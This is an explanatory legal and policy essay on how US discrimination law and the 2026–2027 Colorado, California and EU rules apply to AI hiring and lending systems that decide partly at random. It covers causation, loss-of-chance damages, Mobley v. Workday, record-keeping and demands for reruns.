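If the lender accepts repeat applications and makes a fresh draw each time, persistence can matter more than the name. Someone who applies twice under name B has a 77% chance of getting the loan, compared with 60% for someone who applies once under name A. In the system that approves both names 56% of the time, a second attempt raises the chance to 81%. People with a broker, or a friend who knows how these systems work, will hear about this first. Others will take a refusal as a judgement on their finances and give up. An erratic system can therefore disadvantage a group that is less likely to retry, even if names have no effect on its decisions.

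Retrying also helps the people the bias hurts. If everyone applied up to three times, approval would rise to 94% under A and 89% under B, and the gap would shrink from 8 points to less than 5. But not everyone will reapply, particularly if each application carries a fee or leaves a mark on a credit record.

The lender could store its first decision and return it whenever someone resubmits the same file. That removes the advantage of resubmitting, but it makes an unlucky first decision final, at least at that lender. The lender could instead automatically reassess everyone it refuses, so that nobody has to know to ask. More people would then get loans, so a lender with a fixed budget would have to tighten its criteria for everyone.

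## Proving and assigning responsibility

An audit can show that a system approves the same file 60% of the time under name A and 52% of the time under name B, but it can't show that the system would have approved a particular refused applicant under a different name. American courts have long had to connect evidence about groups with claims by individuals, mostly in employment cases.

### Single acts, neutral rules and regular practices

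Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An applicant can sue for *disparate treatment* if the employer treated her worse because of one of these traits. A single act is enough, so an employer can't defend itself by pointing out that most of its decisions were fair.

The applicant has to prove intent, and it is unsettled whether an employer intends what its software does. Zollo and colleagues note that lawyers often take the rule to mean that the protected trait should not be a direct input to an algorithm. A résumé has no field for race, but the model may react to the applicant's name. An employer that keeps using the system after reading an audit that shows an 8-point gap will find it harder to deny intent.

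*Disparate impact* covers a neutral practice that excludes one group more than another, whether or not the employer intended it. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary, but still loses if it refused an equally good alternative with a smaller gap. This doctrine suits a steady shift in probability, because the evidence is a difference in rates. The usual rule of thumb, from 1978 federal guidelines, treats a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. It would miss the 8-point gap, because 52% is 87% of 60%. Courts also consider statistical significance, and with 1,000 applicants in each group the gap would be 3.6 standard errors. A system that approves everyone 56% of the time has no disparate impact, even if its decisions are arbitrary.

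The government or a class of employees can also allege a *pattern or practice* of discrimination. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Justice Department sued a trucking company that had kept Black and Hispanic workers out of long-distance driving jobs. The Supreme Court required proof that discrimination was the company's standard operating procedure, not just a matter of isolated, accidental or sporadic acts.

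A court should treat intermittent bias as a regular practice, because the same software gives every applicant under name B the same worse odds every time. The bias looks sporadic if the court examines the outputs, since most of these applicants get the same decision they would have got under name A. A demeaning stereotype in one reference letter in a thousand is a weaker case. An employer could fairly call it isolated the first time, but less fairly after an audit has measured the rate.

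### When the totals balance

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), four Black state employees had failed a written test required for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of White candidates. The state then used an affirmative-action program to choose among those who had passed, and it promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the White ones. The state argued that this favorable "bottom line" was a complete defense.

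The Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer may not discriminate against some members of a group even if it treats other members well. The dissenters thought that a disparate-impact claim should fail when the group's totals are favorable, because such a claim depends on those totals.

Under *Teal*, if a name helps on half of the files and hurts on the other half, the employer can't excuse the harm by pointing to the zero average. But the plaintiffs in *Teal* could show that one step, the test, had unequal pass rates. When the average gap is zero, an applicant whose name hurts only on files like hers can't show this for any step. She would probably have to sue for disparate treatment, using repeated runs of her own file through the system as evidence.

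### Who would have succeeded under the other name?

Suppose the system approves 45% of applicants under a reference name and 40% under another. Of 1,000 applicants with the second name, it refuses 600. How many of those 600 it would have approved under the reference name depends on what happens to the random element in each decision when the name changes.

| Luck when the name changes | Refused applicants who would have succeeded | Share of the 600 |
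|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 50 | 8% |
| Is drawn afresh | 270 | 45% |
| Reverses as far as possible | 450 | 75% |

In the first row, each applicant keeps the same random number, as with a shared seed, so only the 50 whose numbers fall between 0.40 and 0.45 would have gone from refused to approved under the reference name. In the second row, the 600 refused applicants each get a new draw with a 45% chance of approval. The last row is a mathematical upper limit, since the system would approve 450 of the 1,000 under the reference name, and all 450 could be among the refused. It is hard to imagine a real system behaving this way, but the approval rates alone don't rule it out.

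The 45% figure overstates the effect of the name, because 240 of the 600 would succeed on a second draw under their own name. The change of name accounts for only 30 of the 270 successes. Even with a fair system that approves both names 56% of the time, a refused applicant given a fresh draw under the other name would succeed 56% of the time. A court that relied on fresh draws would conclude that she probably lost the job because of her name, although the name had no effect.

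In civil cases, a plaintiff usually has to show that her claim is more than 50% likely to be true. At 8% or 45%, none of the 600 meets that standard, even though the audit shows that the group lost about 50 places because of the name. Courts have faced this problem in toxic chemical cases, where many look for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk of disease. By the same logic, the system would have to refuse applicants under the second name at more than twice the reference rate. With a 60% refusal rate, that would take a gap of more than 30 points, which intermittent bias will rarely produce.

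Since 1991, a plaintiff alleging disparate treatment under Title VII has only had to show that race or another listed trait was a motivating factor in the decision. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision without considering the trait, the court can order it to change its practice and pay legal fees, but can't award damages or the job. With the 45% and 40% rates, the employer can prove that the decision would have been the same under either of the first two assumptions. With the 60% and 52% rates, it can prove this only if applicants' luck is assumed to stay the same. The decision would then have been the same for 83% of refused applicants, compared with 40% if they got a fresh draw. Age claims fall under a different statute, and the plaintiff must prove that age made the difference.

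These calculations assume that every applicant has the same odds. Suppose instead that the system always approves 400 of the 1,000 under both names, always refuses 550, and approves the other 50 only under the reference name. The overall rates are again 45% and 40%, but running each file repeatedly under both names would identify the 50, and each could prove her case. An audit that measures only the average rates would assign them the same 8% as everyone else.

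### Paying for a lost chance

Some courts treat a lost chance as an injury. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. The patient would probably have died anyway, but Washington's Supreme Court let the family's claim go ahead. Courts that accept this reasoning usually award a share of the full damages in proportion to the lost chance.

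Suppose each lost job was worth $12,000. The 600 refused applicants would each receive one twelfth of that, or $1,000. The employer would pay $600,000 in total, which is the value of the 50 jobs the group lost because of the name. Under the ordinary standard, the employer would pay nothing, or $12,000 to each of the 600 if the plaintiffs could show a probability above 50%.

The federal appeals court in Chicago recommended this approach for discrimination cases in *Doll v. Brown* (1996). Some courts have done something similar in class actions by calculating a group's total loss and dividing it among the members. But loss of chance is not the general rule, and many states reject it even for patients. The main objection is that it compensates people who lost nothing, since 550 of the 600 would have been refused anyway if luck had stayed the same. Another is that nobody can measure the lost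 chance reliably. That objection is much weaker here than in medicine, because an auditor can estimate the chance by running the same file a thousand times, which is impossible with a patient's late diagnosis. Proportional damages seem the best fit for a steady shift in probability.

### What current rules require

No rule in the table below requires anyone to run the same file more than once. It gives their status in early December 2026.

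| Rule | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | A yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring and promotion tools, with published results |
| California employment regulations | In force since October 2025 | Four years of records, including data from automated decisions |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | In force since January 2026 | No use of AI in employment with a discriminatory effect, and notice to workers |
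| California privacy regulations | Apply from January 1, 2027 | Notice, access to information about the decision, and in many cases an opt-out or a human appeal |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Applies to decisions from January 1, 2027 | Three years of records, an explanation and human review |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Apply to hiring and credit systems from December 2, 2027 | Automatic logs, declared accuracy and consistent performance |

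A New York audit compares groups' selection rates, or the rates at which they score above the median, and has no pass mark. The auditor can use a single outcome per applicant, so a system that gives everyone a 56% chance of selection would look almost perfect. California's employment regulations come closer to rewarding good tests, because the quality and scope of an employer's anti-bias testing can count as evidence in a discrimination case. A plaintiff could argue that a test was poor because it ran each applicant's file only once.

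The EU AI Act comes closest to a rule on consistency. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifetime. This most naturally means that their level of performance must stay steady over time, so a system that decided borderline files at random could comply if it was equally accurate every month. Article 12 requires automatic logs, which both the provider and the user of the system must keep for at least six months. Neither article refers to random seeds or repeated answers.

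The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 delayed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new date as December 2, 2027. The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This helps auditors, who can't compare groups of real applicants without knowing who belongs to which group.

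US federal policy has moved away from disparate impact. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, later told its staff to close complaints that relied on the doctrine alone. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the agency also deleted its guidance on assessing the adverse impact of AI tools. For lenders, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in November 2025 to remove the doctrine from its credit regulation. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't remove it, so employees and applicants can still sue.

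### Colorado's duty to explain a random refusal

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced a broader 2024 statute that never took effect, applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions on jobs, loans, housing and several other matters. A *deployer*, the business that uses the tool, has 30 days to give anyone it turns down a plain-language account of the decision and the tool's role. If the person asks, it must also offer human review where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and must not simply default to the system's output.

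Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, a deployer would break the law if it couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons for the tool's influence on an adverse decision. This is awkward for a lender whose system picks its decisions partly at random. If the system refuses an application because of a missed payment, but approves the same application in 52% of runs, the missed payment only partly explains the refusal, and an honest explanation would also mention chance. The draft would also allow a deployer to tell people how often the tool produces each of its common outputs across all consumers. A lender could do the same for an applicant's own file by running it ten times and reporting how often each decision came up.

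The Department revised the draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the final rules will appear only shortly before January 1. The Department has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this statement doesn't bind it later.

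Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If a violation can be corrected, the attorney general has to offer 60 days to correct it, unless it was knowing or repeated. A refused applicant can still sue under existing discrimination law. She can ask the deployer to correct false data about her, but the law doesn't require the deployer to correct predictions or scores, so she can't demand that the system be run again on the ground that the first result was unlucky.

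### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring tools, Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that employers make the decisions. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible that employers had delegated the rejection and advancement of candidates to the software. That would make Workday their agent and potentially liable.

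In May 2025 the court gave preliminary permission for applicants aged 40 or over to sue together. According to Bloomberg Government, the court accepted that Mobley had adequately alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. A similar argument supports treating a steady shift in probability as a regular practice. HR Dive reports that Workday has also disputed whether the federal age law lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims.

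More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group, in filings summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that for most of these people there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Employers choose whether to switch the features on, and the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both the 112 employers that had enabled one and the nearly 500 that had not. Workday also says the data it handed over contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The judge will hear the motions on March 9, 2027.

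None of this shows whether the tools discriminate. But an applicant who can't establish that a system processed her file can't address the harder question of whether its output depended on her name or on chance.

### What developers, deployers and auditors control

Responsibility should follow control, and for a sampled system several parties control different things.

| Party | Can control | Cannot control |
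|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Versions, default settings, support for seeds, and notice of changes | The deployer's instructions and decision rule |
| Deployer | Instructions, chosen settings, number of draws, decision rule, human review and records | Unannounced changes and server load at a hosted service |
| Auditor | Cases, number of draws, statistical tests and what the report discloses | Whether the deployer keeps the audited settings |

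Colorado's law requires courts in discrimination cases to divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share. A developer is liable only if its tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer had intended, marketed or agreed to. Contracts that shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other are generally void. The law also requires developers to tell deployers about material updates, including changes to model parameters and default settings that are likely to affect outputs. A developer that raised the default temperature of a lending tool would probably have to tell deployers.

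Most of a developer's duties don't apply when a lender builds its own loan system on a chatbot company's general-purpose model that was never marketed or licensed for such decisions. The lender then bears nearly all of the responsibility. That is reasonable for the instructions and settings, which the lender chose, but less so for variation caused by the hosting service, which the lender can measure but not prevent. A lender that can't get advance notice of changes or a fixed model version from its supplier should probably use a different supplier.

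Auditors have a more limited responsibility because they don't make the decisions. But a lender may rely on a clean report to keep a biased system running, so an auditor should state the smallest gap that the audit could have detected.

### Records that make a past decision checkable

Colorado's deployers must keep records "reasonably necessary" to demonstrate compliance, and the statute mentions version identifiers and changelogs as examples. Those are not enough to examine a single decision later. For that, a deployer needs to store:

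- The full prompt exactly as sent, including hidden instructions and any documents the system retrieved.
- The model version, date, time, settings and seed, in the same detail as an audit report.
- The complete output, and the rule or person that turned it into a decision.
- Every other draw for the same file, including discarded ones.

Discarded outputs are easy to overlook. If the software automatically retries after an unusable answer, or an employee reruns a file because the first result looked odd, the final output alone is misleading. The discarded outputs could also show that employees gave second chances more often to applicants with some names than with others.

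If the decision is a single word and the service reports token probabilities, the deployer should save the probability of "approve" as well. That number shows how close the decision was without sampling the model again. It is less useful when the model reasons first, because the probability then applies only to the last step of that line of reasoning.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the Colorado and California rules and notes that California gives people access to the specific output and the parameters behind it. A refused applicant could use this access to confirm that a system had processed her file, which is the fact now in dispute in *Mobley*. Storing complete loan files creates a privacy risk, however, so the deployer should restrict access to them and delete them when the retention period ends.

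### Should a complainant be able to demand a rerun?

A rerun can mean several things, and they prove different facts.

An auditor can test whether a record is genuine by replaying the original prompt with the same model version, settings and seed. If the service is fully reproducible, the output should match the record word for word. On most hosted services a mismatch proves little, because rounding alone can change the output. Replaying the prompt with only the name changed gives the "same luck" comparison from the causation example, but only for a one-word decision, since sharing a seed rarely helps with longer outputs.

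Running the unchanged file through the system again tests whether the decision is stable. If the system reverses its refusal, the file alone didn't determine that refusal. A reversal doesn't show whether the system discriminates, since a fair system with a 56% approval rate would reverse a refusal more often than the biased one at 52%. One approval among several attempts isn't strong evidence of anything either, because at a 40% approval rate, five runs include at least one approval 92% of the time.

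A test for discrimination needs repeated draws under both names, about 600 per name to detect the 8-point gap and about 1,530 per name to detect the gap between 45% and 40%. At five cents a draw, the first test would cost $60 and the second about $150, far less than a lawsuit. However, if many applicants tested their own files, some would get a statistically significant result by chance, so a court should not treat one such result as conclusive.

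Lenders might object that reruns would let people keep trying until they succeed, but both sides can prevent this by agreeing on the number of draws beforehand and treating a rerun as evidence, never as a replacement for the decision. A stronger objection is that a rerun tests the current system, which may differ from the one that made the decision. Providers may retire even a dated model version within 18 months, while Colorado requires records to be kept for three years, so a complainant may have a complete record of a decision that nobody can repeat.

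The right to a rerun should come early. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado draft by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, argues that a right to review is worth little unless a person can identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. Running the model ten more times on a refused applicant's file, and sending her the results with the explanation, would show her whether her case was clear or close. It would also give the human reviewer a reason to look again at close cases. The lender could do these reruns automatically while the model is still available.

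Paired tests under different names are better suited to regulators and courts, which can compare many files and correct for the number of tests. American courts can already order them, because federal procedure lets a party in a lawsuit ask to test or sample the other side's electronic records and equipment. If the model may disappear before the case reaches that stage, the plaintiff should ask the court to have the model's outputs sampled and preserved immediately.
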